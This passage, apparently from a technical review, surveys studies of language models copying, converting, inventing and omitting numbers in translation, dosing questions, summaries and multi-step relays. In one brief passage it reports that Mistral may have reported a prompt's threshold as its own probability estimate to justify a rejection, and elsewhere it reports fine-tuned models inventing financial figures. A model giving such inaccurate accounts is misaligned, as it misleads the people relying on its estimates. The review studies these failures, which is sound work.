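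### Large units and conversions in the middle of a calculation

Translation between Chinese and English produces similar power-of-ten errors. English has words for a thousand, a million and a billion, while Chinese has *wan* for ten thousand and *yi* for a hundred million. So 1,000 *yi* is 100 billion, and a translator has to move the decimal point as well as replace the word.

*Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine open models translate ten kinds of numbers from real business texts between Chinese and English. Large units were the hardest in both directions. On average, the models translated 81.9% of them correctly into Chinese and 78% into English, compared with about 99% for ordinary decimals. The best model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reached 94.9% and 98.9%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Llama-3.1-70B did better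 than the 8B version at translating large units into Chinese but worse at translating them into English.

One test sentence gave a company's revenue as 1,000 *yi* dollars ($100 billion), its net profit as 5,000 *wan* ($50 million) and its assets as 3,500 *yi* ($350 billion). Llama-3.1-8B translated the revenue as $10 billion, the 70B version translated the profit as $500 million, and the 405B version translated the assets as $3.5 trillion. Google Translate got every amount right, and Tang and colleagues count its translation as accurate. But the translation as printed omits "net profit", so the $50 million appears to be revenue, which is a misattribution by the definitions used here.

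Giving Llama-3.1-8B the conversion rules raised its score only from 87.3% to 89.7% for translations into English. Using ordinary code to convert the amounts and correct the translation worked better.

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* and in the translation test, the model had to do the conversion itself. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) studied what happens when an earlier step has already changed the unit. They gave 13 models a school-level word problem with the beginning of a solution and asked them to finish it. In one version, the beginning contained a correct but unhelpful conversion, such as a runner's total of 240 minutes given as 14,400 seconds when the question asked for hours.

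Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. Ministral 3B lost 33 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini 20, while GPT 5.2 lost 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2. The real losses are probably smaller, because many of the questions don't specify a unit. If a question asks only how long something takes, 9,600 seconds may be as correct as 160 minutes, but the scoring would count it as wrong. With only 100 problems per test, differences of two or three points between the larger models could be due to chance.

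An arithmetic error lowered scores by 18 points on average, more than a changed unit did. GPT 5.2 lost 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. GPT-4o-mini used the incorrect 42 + 14 = 54 in its answer, while Gemini 3 Flash flagged $40 − $7 = $89 as a typo and recalculated.

### When the model expects a different number

A model may also replace the figure in a text with the one it would give without the text. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took 249 questions about drug doses from a medical reference work, multiplied the dose in the supporting text by factors from 0.1 to 10, and asked six models the questions with the altered text. For example, the original text gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the text. It adopted the text's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when it was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

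In general, the further the supplied figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model used it. Models also used the text less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. Across the test's six subjects, which included news and sports records, GPT-4o followed a wrong text in 60.8% of cases where its own answer had been right, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. When the text was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models followed the text in about 90% of cases.

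Whether a model should reject a figure depends on its task. An assistant that answers a doctor's question should not repeat a tenfold overdose. But a stage that extracts limits from a trial protocol has to report them as written, even if a limit is deliberately set unusually low. If it writes 20 mg where the protocol has 12 mg, it raises the limit by two thirds, and the new figure looks more normal than the original. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept to the text more often when prompted to follow it strictly than when prompted to use its judgment.

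Even when the text was correct, the models got some dose questions wrong. GPT-4o answered 86.3% of them correctly, compared with 99% of the questions about names, and Llama-3 answered only 59.8% of the dose questions correctly. GPT-4o had generated the questions, so some of this gap may come from ambiguous questions.

Those models were from 2024. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) used the same altered doses to test newer methods for combining a model's own knowledge with a supplied text. Without the text, the models were wrong on 56% to 58% of the dose questions they answered, so their knowledge offered little protection. The paper's method reduced a Qwen model's error rate but did not reach a low risk of error at any setting.

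The original design also can't show whether a model that prefers 20 mg to 300 mg recognizes the usual dose or simply prefers the more cautious number. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) proposes to separate these explanations by pairing 166 real thresholds from US drug labels with altered ones and asking about a case that falls between the two. For example, if the label sets a minimum age of 12 and the altered rule sets it at 17, the question is about a 14-year-old. The real threshold is the stricter one in about half of the pairs, so a general preference for caution would not be mistaken for knowledge of the label.

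### Comparing a figure with a limit

A stage can copy a limit correctly and still apply it wrongly. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, many of them from Reddit posts. The correct answer to each was yes, no, or that the question lacked necessary information. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day because the total stayed within the 4,000 mg daily limit, but it did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

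The researchers also repeated the test with the dosing rules in the prompt, which improved the accuracy of all eight models. The newest, GPT-5.6-terra, rose from 54.8% to 67%, but it still approved 14.9% of the forbidden doses, the same share as without the rules. For GPT-5.4-mini, wrong approvals increased from 22.8% to 28.9%, and it became much worse at recognizing that information was missing. Giving a stage the source again just before it acts, as the theory recommends, therefore makes the right limit available but doesn't ensure that the stage applies it.

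A checklist covering strength, earlier doses, timing and missing details had the opposite effect. GPT-5.4-mini then approved no forbidden doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, slightly below the score for always answering yes. It mostly replied that information was missing. A developer who measured only wrong approvals would have missed the drop in accuracy.

A limit can also influence the figure that is supposed to be compared with it. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four models to review software changes. Each model had to estimate the probability that a change would fail its tests and then accept or reject it. The rule was to reject if the probability reached

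τ = C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

where C_FA is the cost of accepting a faulty change and C_FR the cost of rejecting a good one. With equal costs, the threshold τ is 0.5. If accepting a faulty change is ten times as costly, it is 1/11, or about 0.091. The costs should affect the decision but not the estimate, since the software change is the same.

Replacing the equal costs in the prompt with the 10:1 costs and their threshold moved the estimates by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Most of that was ordinary variation between runs, since subtracting the differences between repeated runs of the same prompt left 2 to 7 points. The remainder was clearly above zero for Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5, but could be zero for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

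Mistral sometimes reported a threshold from its prompt as its own estimate. In 80 cases, a second model had found no problem with the software change and the prompt contained the threshold of about 0.091. Mistral's estimate was exactly the threshold in 37 of these cases, and in none of 80 matching cases where the prompt left it out. When the costs were changed to 20:1, the threshold became about 0.048, and 18 of 40 estimates matched it.

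Every one of these estimates came with a decision to reject. Mistral may have copied the threshold, shifted its estimate towards it, or decided to reject first and then given the lowest probability that justified doing so. Kudum and colleagues can't tell which of these happened. In each case the result is a misattribution. In the dosing example, a stage that estimates how much of a drug the child needs could similarly return the 2.1 mg maximum as its estimate.

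This affected the decisions. For each software problem, the models judged one good and one faulty change, with a penalty of 1 for rejecting the good change and 10 for accepting the faulty one. When the prompt stated these penalties, GPT-5.5's decisions had an average penalty of 3.74 per problem. When code applied the same threshold to the estimates GPT-5.5 had made under equal penalties, the average was 1.08. The code rejected almost every change, and rejecting all of them would have given an average of 1. Still, the result suggests asking for the estimate before a stage sees the limit.

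### Numbers from nowhere

Invention is rare in most of these tests because the questions supply the numbers the model needs. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) studied summaries, where a model is free to add figures. They started with Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing and another on 3,500 examples that also included financial questions and calculations. All versions then summarized 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts.

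When summarizing the texts without currency amounts, the original model added one in 0.8% of its summaries. The version trained on financial writing did so in 96.7%, and the version with extra training in calculation in 90%. One text reported that a company's data center revenue had grown by 142%. The original model kept that figure, but the version trained on financial writing wrote instead that the company had revenue of $1.3 billion and growth of 13%.

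Many of the invented numbers were in stock phrases. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries by the version trained on calculations, whatever the source text was about. Li and Liu call this template injection. They argue that the models had learned what a financial summary usually contains and added it whether or not it was in the source.

Over all 240 texts, the detector flagged invented currency amounts in 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of those from the first trained version and 90.8% of those from the second (the paper's abstract gives this last figure as 98%). These overall rates are less reliable, because the detector sometimes flagged amounts that a model had copied correctly. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real company reports that contained amounts, but manual inspection found no invented amounts in them.

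Li and Liu also conclude that training in calculation makes a model invent more. To rule out an effect of the larger training set, they trained a fourth version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and the detector flagged 64.6% of its summaries. But on synthetic texts this version repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented amounts. On the texts without amounts, the version trained on calculations also invented slightly less than the one trained on 1,000 examples of writing. The study provides strong evidence that this narrow training made a small model invent amounts, but only weak evidence that calculation exercises made it invent more.

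### From one step to a pipeline

Developers can't simply put these success rates into the product rule, because a pipeline normally converts a unit only once. If Mistral Small 4 gets 69.9% of the conversions right and the later stages, however many there are, copy the results perfectly, about 70% of the figures will be correct at the end. In Zeng's experiment, too, most of the loss came from a single change of format. The rate for one step is useful only if the developer knows how often the pipeline performs that step.

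The questions also indicate which number to look for. *ClashEval*, for example, asks for the maximum dose of a particular drug. A stage that summarizes a 30-page protocol gets no such hint and may leave the limit out, and a test that asks about the limit can't detect that error. Most of these tests don't check the rest of the quantity record either. *ClashEval* counts an answer of 30 mg as correct whether or not the model would have passed on the fact that this is a daily maximum for adults.

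Testing a single step can also understate the risk, because the model still has the source. Gemini 3 Flash could correct the $89 because it had the original problem, which a later stage in a pipeline may not have.

The tests that isolate copying and conversion mostly used small open models, and the drug-dose test used commercial models from 2024. Only the tests of judgment included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-terra, and copying a number was the easy part of those tests. None of the tests included the strongest models of December 2026. Those models may copy a short list of doses almost without error, but a developer would have to test them on the pipeline's own documents to find out.

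## Hand-checked summaries and descriptions of tables

A summary has no single right answer to check it against, unlike a question about a maximum dose. The model chooses which numbers to mention, describes what they refer to in its own words and sometimes calculates new ones, so someone has to compare the summary with its source to find the errors. Researchers did this before large language models were in wide use, starting with computer-written reports of basketball games.

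### Basketball reports

A box score is a table of a game's statistics, such as the points each player scored. By 2017, researchers were training neural networks to turn box scores into short game reports, which often contained factual errors. Thomson and Reiter (2020) proposed in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* that annotators mark and classify each error instead of rating the whole text's accuracy on a scale.

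*Generation Challenges* (2021) used this procedure on 90 texts from three systems. An annotator compares each statement with the box score, marks the wrong word or number, names the type of error and writes down the correction. In one text, the Memphis Grizzlies, with a record of 5-2, beat the Phoenix Suns 102-91 on a Monday after outscoring them 59-42 in the first half. The final score is right, but the record should be 5-0, the day Wednesday and the half-time score 46-52, which makes three wrong numbers and one wrong name. The Suns led at half-time, so "outscoring" is wrong too. The text also says that a player is averaging 19 points so far this season. The annotator notes that this is very hard to check, because the data sources give averages for whole seasons and not up to a particular date.

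An experienced annotator can need 30 minutes to check a 300-word text this way, according to *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020). At that speed, a 3,000-word report takes five hours, which helps to explain why most hand-checked samples are small. Thomson and Reiter wanted researchers to use such annotations mainly to test cheaper methods.

### HERMAN

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes HERMAN, an early automatic method. When a summarization model produces several candidate summaries of an article, HERMAN scores each one on how well the article supports its dates, amounts and other quantities, then selects the highest-scoring one.

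Zhao and colleagues trained HERMAN on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by professional writers. They labeled the original summaries as verified. To create unverified examples, they replaced the quantities in a summary with others of the same type from the article, so the errors in the training data were misattributed quantities.

However, the "verified" label was unreliable. About 55% of the article-summary pairs had a quantity in the summary, but the article contained the same quantity words in fewer than 16% of the test pairs. Many of the "verified" quantities must have been reworded or missing from the article. The evidence that HERMAN worked is also indirect. The summaries it chose had a better balance of precision and recall in their word overlap with the reference summaries, and readers in a preliminary test preferred them, but neither result measures how many numbers were wrong.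 Re-ranking also can't produce a correct summary if every candidate contains an error.

*Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (White, 2022) looked for a cause of wrong numbers in summaries inside eight summarization models of that time. White used a small network to try to recover quantities from each model's internal representation of its input. The network often did no better than it did with a model that had never learned to summarize. The finding may not apply to most current language models, which lack the separate component these models had for reading the input.

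### Financial reports in 2024

In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had five commercial models summarize the management discussion in 1,000 annual reports of US companies. These discussions averaged about 17,000 words and about 480 numbers. The lead author then checked every number in the summaries that Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 wrote for 20 reports.

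For each number in a summary, the first step was to extract every sentence of the report that contained the same number, including in other formats such as 1M for 1,000,000. If the number had the same meaning in one of these sentences, it was correct. If not, the annotator searched the entire report and, if that also failed, recorded the type of error and the reason.

| Error type | Example | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
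| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context mismatch | a profit of $75 million becomes a debt of $75 million | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Rounding error | a value rounded wrongly | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Arithmetic error | loans of $300 million and $250 million become $600 million | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Fabricated number | a net income of $39 million that is not in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
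| All errors | | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

(For Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the four types add up to less than the total.)

These percentages correspond to roughly 16 wrong numbers out of 247 for Claude 2.0, 10 out of 252 for Claude 2.1 and 7 out of 122 for GPT-4. With so few errors, the order of the models could be due to chance. The order also depends on whether errors are counted per number or per summary. GPT-4 used about half as many numbers as the Claude models, so it had the fewest errors per summary, at 0.35 compared with 0.5 for Claude 2.1 and 0.8 for Claude 2.0.

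The largest category, context mismatch, is the same error as misattribution, and it also occurs in research papers written by AI agents. But its frequency here depends on one person's judgment, and one of the published examples is doubtful. In that example, the summary correctly gives marketplace subscriptions as 89% of 2018 revenue but omits that the report gives the same share for 2017.

Cao and colleagues also tried a longer prompt with step-by-step instructions to use only stated numbers or verified calculations, round correctly and keep the context clear. In a sample of ten summaries per model, GPT-4 made far fewer errors with this prompt, but Claude 2.1 did not. All three models date from 2023, so the error rates are only of historical interest.

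### Larger tables and newer models

*T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on writing full reports from 457 real tables from industry and public statistics. There were too many reports to check by hand, so software turned each statement with a number into a question, and three models tried to calculate the answer from the table by writing code. If at least two agreed, the test compared the report's number with their answer. Otherwise it left the number out of the score, and these excluded numbers may well be the harder ones.

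DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score, 62.7%, an average of numerical accuracy, coverage and general quality. Its numerical accuracy was 53.5%, the unweighted average of its scores on four kinds of tables: 74.6% for single tables, 57.6% for multiple tables, 53.4% for tables with a complex structure and 28.4% for extremely large ones. Only 38 of the 457 tables were extremely large, but they count for a quarter of the numerical accuracy score. Without them, numerical accuracy would be about 62%.

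The very large tables also test more than the handling of numbers. They had almost 12 million cells on average, and the software cut off whatever didn't fit into a model's context window. A model that has seen only the first part of a column can't give its correct total. Ordinary database code would suit the task much better.

The models made some errors even with tables that fit. DeepSeek-R1 added up a column of prices incorrectly and took gross sales from the wrong table. Experts wrote reports for 50 of the questions, and other annotators scored these 96.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.6 for DeepSeek-R1. The models in this test, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the strongest.

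Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) compared models on five kinds of data in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*. A 2024 study by Kasner and Dušek used the same kinds of data and found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts by open models with 7 billion parameters. The newer study used GPT-5.1 as the judge and counted errors per text, including errors in words as well as numbers.

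| System | Wikidata entries | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with extra training | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The extra training used texts that a larger model had written about similar data. It made the small model better than GPT-4.1 in four of the five domains, but the small model still made almost six times as many errors as GPT-4.1 in weather forecasts. A hockey game came to about 335 tokens of data and a forecast to about 3,300, so the forecast required much more selection and condensing. Testing the small model only on hockey would not have revealed its problem with forecasts.

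Three people also annotated 240 of the texts. Their ranking of the systems was close to GPT-5.1's. They agreed well with each other on which facts were incorrect, but much less on which statements were misleading or impossible to check. A limit stated without its condition could easily be labeled misleading rather than incorrect, because every word of it may be true.

There is less evidence on newer models, but it suggests that finding a number is easier for them than using it. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to build financial models from source documents. Human graders found that both extracted the relevant information well. But both often linked projections to the wrong periods or combined unrelated quantities in one formula. They also often replaced formulas with fixed values, so a figure can't be traced to its calculation or updated at a later stage. *FinVerBench*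 (2026) cites a similar gap in an earlier test, FAITH, where top models answered 95.6% of simple lookups correctly but almost none of the calculations with several variables.

### Two ways to match numbers automatically

The simplest automatic check is NumPrec, the share of numbers in a summary that also occur in the source. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) used it in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement Summarization* to score summaries of court judgments. GPT-4 Turbo scored up to 0.986, and a smaller model trained on legal texts scored as low as 0.819.

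NumPrec catches some invented numbers. One judgment mentioned 29,500 rupees, but its summary gave 26,500 and 27,000, neither of which appears in the judgment. Another summary changed $2.5 million to 4.5 million. Deroy and colleagues suspect that the model confused the amount with "Clause 4.5" of a contract. NumPrec would miss this error because 4.5 appears in the judgment.

NumPrec also counts some correct numbers as wrong. In the financial study, about 24% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries did not occur in the reports, so its NumPrec would have been about 0.76, but the hand check found errors in only 4%. For the similar Claude 2.0, 86% of the numbers without an exact match came from rounding, subtraction or other simple operations. GPT-4 copied more of its numbers from the reports and would have scored about 0.92, although its error rate in the hand check was no lower.

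The Composite Hallucination Index by Katwe and colleagues is more permissive. A number in the summary counts as matched if it meets any one of four conditions:

- **Exact:** the values are equal after a change of format, as with 2,500 and 2.5K.
- **Tolerance:** the values differ by no more than 5%, as with 2,487,000 and "approximately 2.5 million".
- **Derived:** the value follows from numbers in the source, as when quarterly revenues of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion become $2.5 billion for the half-year.
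- **Temporal:** two expressions refer to the same date, as with "last Tuesday" and the date itself.

These conditions accept many of the legitimate changes that NumPrec rejects. But the 5% rule applies equally to limits and descriptions, so if the source sets a limit of 100 and the summary gives 104, the number counts as correct. Numbers are also judged the same with or without the word "approximately", so a summary can round without telling the reader.

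A percentage is also a poor measure of distance on some scales. If a protocol requires stopping a treatment at a body temperature of 38 °C, a summary that gives 39.5 °C is off by 3.9% and passes, even though 38 °C is a mild fever and 39.5 °C is a high one. But the rule is strict for small counts, since changing 4 doses to 5 is a 25% error.

The derived condition weakens as the source gets longer. The financial articles in the tests by Katwe and colleagues averaged 11.4 quantities, which gives about 60 possible pairs to add or subtract. An annual report with 480 numbers has about 115,000 pairs, so an invented number could easily match the sum or difference of one by chance.

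We can compare the two methods using an invented rule: "Patients over 40 kg may take no more than 100 mg per day." Each summary below leaves the rest of the rule unchanged.

| Change in the summary | NumPrec | Composite index | Careful annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 104 mg instead of 100 mg | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| 40 mg instead of 100 mg | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| "at least" instead of "no more than" | accepts | accepts | rejects |
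| 0.1 g instead of 100 mg | rejects | accepts only if the software converts units | accepts |

The index accepts the 40 mg because the source contains a 40.

Katwe and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of news summaries written by 16 systems. The part of the index that covers quantities correlated only 0.07 with the ratings for factual consistency. This is weak evidence against the quantity score, because the ratings covered all facts and 81.6% of the summaries had received the highest rating. But the comparison also provides no real support for using the score to find wrong numbers.

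### Conditions that disappear

A summary can also keep the numbers but drop the conditions that limit them, or drop both. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, so a later stage would have no figures to check.

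Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalized if it applied to a whole category without a quantifier, used the present tense or recommended an action. By this definition, 20% of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 89% of Llama 3.3's. Summaries by the three Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

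Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, compared with a plain request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). At that ratio, a rate of 50% would rise to about 66%. In the medical summaries, the rate of generalized conclusions rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek and from 65% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test a prompt that names the details to keep, such as dose, duration and population, so their result is not evidence against one. A lower randomness setting reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

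These rates don't measure how often a model drops a numerical condition, because changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" is enough to count as a generalization, even though it leaves every part of a quantity record intact. The tests also ended in March 2025. But the dulaglutide example shows a kind of loss that number matching can't detect, since the summary has no numbers left to match.

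Some newer methods count such losses separately. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to check financial summaries for ten types of error, including incorrect numbers, omitted qualifiers and overgeneralization. By these criteria, a summary that gave the right dose but left out the 26 weeks could fail for omitting a qualifier.

### How human writers compare

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85). The comparison did not include Claude, and press officers or journalists might have generalized more than these experts did.

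The nearest comparison for wrong numbers comes from the *Nikkei* corrections in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. Of the 79 corrections to numbers, 29 were for wrong values, 24 for dates, 15 for a wrong number of digits and 11 for units or periods. One changed "per barrel" to "per gallon". The study also examined 620 incorrect answers by language models from two existing collections. Only one was a mistake in digits, in units or periods, or in choosing between Japanese characters that sound the same, and the study concludes that such mistakes are characteristic of human writers.

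That conclusion probably goes too far. The two collections consist of answers to questions, and in one of them, models had been asked to produce the wrong answers. Models do make errors of scale when a task requires conversion, as Mistral Small 4 did with centimeters and meters. The corrections also can't show whether people or models make more errors, because they include only mistakes that editors missed and someone later noticed, and nobody counted the correct numbers.

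The same study tested whether GPT-5.4 could find the errors in newspaper text without seeing any source. On artificial errors, 79% of the words it marked were actual errors, but it found only 39% of the errors, for a combined score (F1) of 52%. On 147 real corrections, its F1 was 16.9%. It did relatively well on units and digits, where a mistake often produces an absurd value, whereas reporting a company's capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million produces a plausible one.

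### Omissions

Most of these checks start from the numbers in the output, so they miss any number that the output leaves out. In the financial study, Claude 2.1 used about 12 numbers per summary, from reports that each had almost 490. An annotator could have confirmed that all 12 were correct without learning whether the summary had left out a minimum cash balance that the company's lender required.

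A number's position in a document may affect whether it appears in the summary. More than 60% of the GPT-4 content that Cao and colleagues could trace came from the first fifth of the report. GPT-4 still drew more on the beginning when the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, so the overview that opens such reports may not fully explain this pattern. The Claude models drew evenly on the whole shuffled text. Numbers that appeared only in tables made up about 60% of the numbers in the reports but only 8% of those in Claude 2.1's summaries and 5% of those in GPT-4's.

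Checking whether each sentence follows from the source doesn't reveal omissions either. Katwe and colleagues give the example of a bank that reports $42.4 billion in revenue (up 21%), $22.9 billion in net interest income, and $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans because of a possible recession. A summary that left out the $1.5 billion got a perfect score from MiniCheck, a program that tests each sentence against the source.

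Their index is supposed to penalize this by comparing the summary with a reference that includes the missing amount. But the published formula for quantities barely lowers the score. If the reference contains all four numbers, a summary with all four scores 0.503, and one without the $1.5 billion scores 0.486. The paper's examples include quantity scores of up to 0.95, which the formula can't produce, so either the formula or the examples must be wrong.

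*T2R-bench* uses an expert-checked list of key points for each question. Its coverage score measures how similar in meaning a report's sentences are to these points, but a sentence can be very similar to a key point without including its number. Song and colleagues used two models to assess how much of the important content each text covered, and found that the small model with extra training had not reduced its errors simply by writing less. This check is useful because a system could reach an error rate of zero by leaving out every number.

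All of these references describe what a good summary for a general reader contains. A stage that approves a payment or sets a dose may need a limit whose absence such a reader would never notice. Before any summary is written, a developer could therefore list the limits that the next stage needs, then check the handoff for each one, including its unit, direction and conditions.

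## Experiments that pass the same content on repeatedly

Researchers use relays to test whether errors build up over several model calls, which a test of a single call can't show. In a relay, a model rewrites a text and passes only the new version to the next call. After several calls, researchers compare the result with the original. The content is supposed to stay the same, so any change in meaning is an error, and researchers don't have to decide which omissions are acceptable, as they would with a summary.

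### From human chains to chains of models

The design comes from research on human culture. Frederic Bartlett introduced it in 1932, and researchers still use such transmission chains to study how information changes as it passes from person to person. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with language models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Each chain had 50 calls, and the models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

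Perez and colleagues measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became, and didn't look at facts or figures. But they use an idea that may also apply to numbers. An attractor is a value that texts drift towards wherever they start. To find one, they fit a line through the results of many chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 1 and I is 0, the chains preserve the value on average. If s is 0, all chains end up near I, whatever the original text. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than the instruction to rephrase. Numbers could have attractors too. In the drug-dose test described earlier, GPT-4o answered 20 mg whether the text said 3, 12 or 300 mg. A stage that did this with limits would turn three different limits into the same one.

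Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, did measure facts. They had small open models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged what share of the statements in each version the original supported. One of the texts was a news item about a lorry that lost its load, and Llama-3.1-8B translated it into Thai and back:

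| Round | What the 50,000 refers to |
| --- | --- |
| Original | a passing car worth £50,000, which the load wrote off |
| 2 | a passing car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | a fine of $50,000 for a bus |
| 50 | compensation of $50,000 for a bus |
| 100 | compensation of $50,000 for a small car |

The digits "50,000" stayed the same through 200 translations, but the currency and the thing they measured changed. By the second round, an exact value had also become an upper bound. Searching each version for "50,000" would have missed these changes. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem, and the study does not score numbers separately.

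Over all texts, the loss depended heavily on the language. Chains through French, German or Dutch lost little, and chains through Thai lost the most. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed several languages and models in one chain, with three to five translations per round, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the statements after ten rounds and 4% after 100. Less randomness reduced the loss, as did a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details. With almost no randomness, a chain through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, much like the rephrasing chains that settled on one sentence.

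Mohamed and colleagues conclude that distortion is unavoidable, but they tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A later experiment with a stronger model found almost no distortion when the task was just to pass on a short message.

### Twelve facts, five formats, six handoffs

That experiment is Zeng's relay of twelve-fact briefs, described earlier. It was published in July 2026 and tested whether the format of a handoff matters. A program wrote the briefs from lists of invented facts, so the right answers were known exactly. For example, a brief about a software migration names the people responsible and gives a deadline in days, the old and new port numbers, a version number, a budget, and the percentage of a first, partial rollout. It also contains rules, such as when the team may install the software. About half of the facts in such a brief are quantities.

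The first call rewrote the brief in one of five formats, and the next five calls had to reissue the whole message in the same format. A grading model then answered twelve questions from the final message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

Zeng used DeepSeek-v4-flash as the strong model in June 2026. Across 100 briefs, it kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. The best format was ordinary prose with an added instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim. With it, all 1,200 facts were still correct after six calls. The score doesn't separate numbers from names, but a score of 100% means that every number it covers was correct.

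The test found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about one fact in 400 over six calls. The program also accepted a percentage if its digits matched, so a message that changed 5% to a plain 5 could pass. In a partial repeat with another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-pro, the result was similar, with 99.5% of the facts keeping their original wording after six calls.

Prose messages written under the instruction also used fewer tokens than messages that followed a schema. JSON with six fixed fields kept 99.8% of the facts but used 194 tokens per message, compared with 143 for the prose. The model also did much more hidden reasoning before it wrote JSON. With that reasoning included, the prose used about 63% fewer tokens.

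In another test, the strong model had to explain which part of the brief was most urgent before passing the brief on. This made its output 24% to 53% longer but changed the share of surviving facts by less than two percentage points. The extra task involved reasoning about the facts without changing them, so the result may not hold for stages that calculate or write a narrative.

### Loss at the first step and loss along the way

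The small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did much worse. Based on the grader's answers, 61% to 82% of the facts survived six calls, depending on the format. Zeng also measured the percentage of facts still present in their original wording, which requires no grading model. The table gives those percentages, with an invented budget written in each format as an example.

| Format | Example | After the first call | After the sixth call |
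| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose with the instruction | The migration has a budget of $4,800. | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Free prose | There is $4,800 for the migration. | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON with fixed fields | "quantities": {"budget": "$4,800"} | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Triples | migration, budget, $4,800 | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Key and value | migration_budget: $4,800 | 72.5% | 59.3% |

JSON's losses came mostly at the first conversion, where the key-value format lost even more. When the model later copied its own messages, 94% of the facts that were correct after the first call were still correct after the sixth in JSON, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats.

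JSON's fixed fields may explain this. In JSON, a budget belongs under "quantities" in every message, while the key-value format lets the model rename it each time. The two formats had similar losses at the first call, according to the grader's answers, but after that the key-value format lost three times as much as JSON. However, Zeng tested only one format with fixed fields, and the model may have done better with JSON because it saw a lot of it in training.

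About 99% of the small model's JSON messages were valid, but a fifth of the facts were already missing or wrong after the first call. A check that only parsed the JSON would have accepted almost all of these messages.

Zeng suggests using a strong model for the first conversion and cheaper models to pass on the JSON, but hasn't tested this. In the dosing example, this would mean using the best model to extract the limits from the sheet. If every stage uses a weak model, prose with the instruction looks better for a short pipeline. It was still slightly ahead of JSON after six calls, though the difference could be chance. Extrapolating from the measured losses suggests that JSON would overtake it after nine or ten calls.

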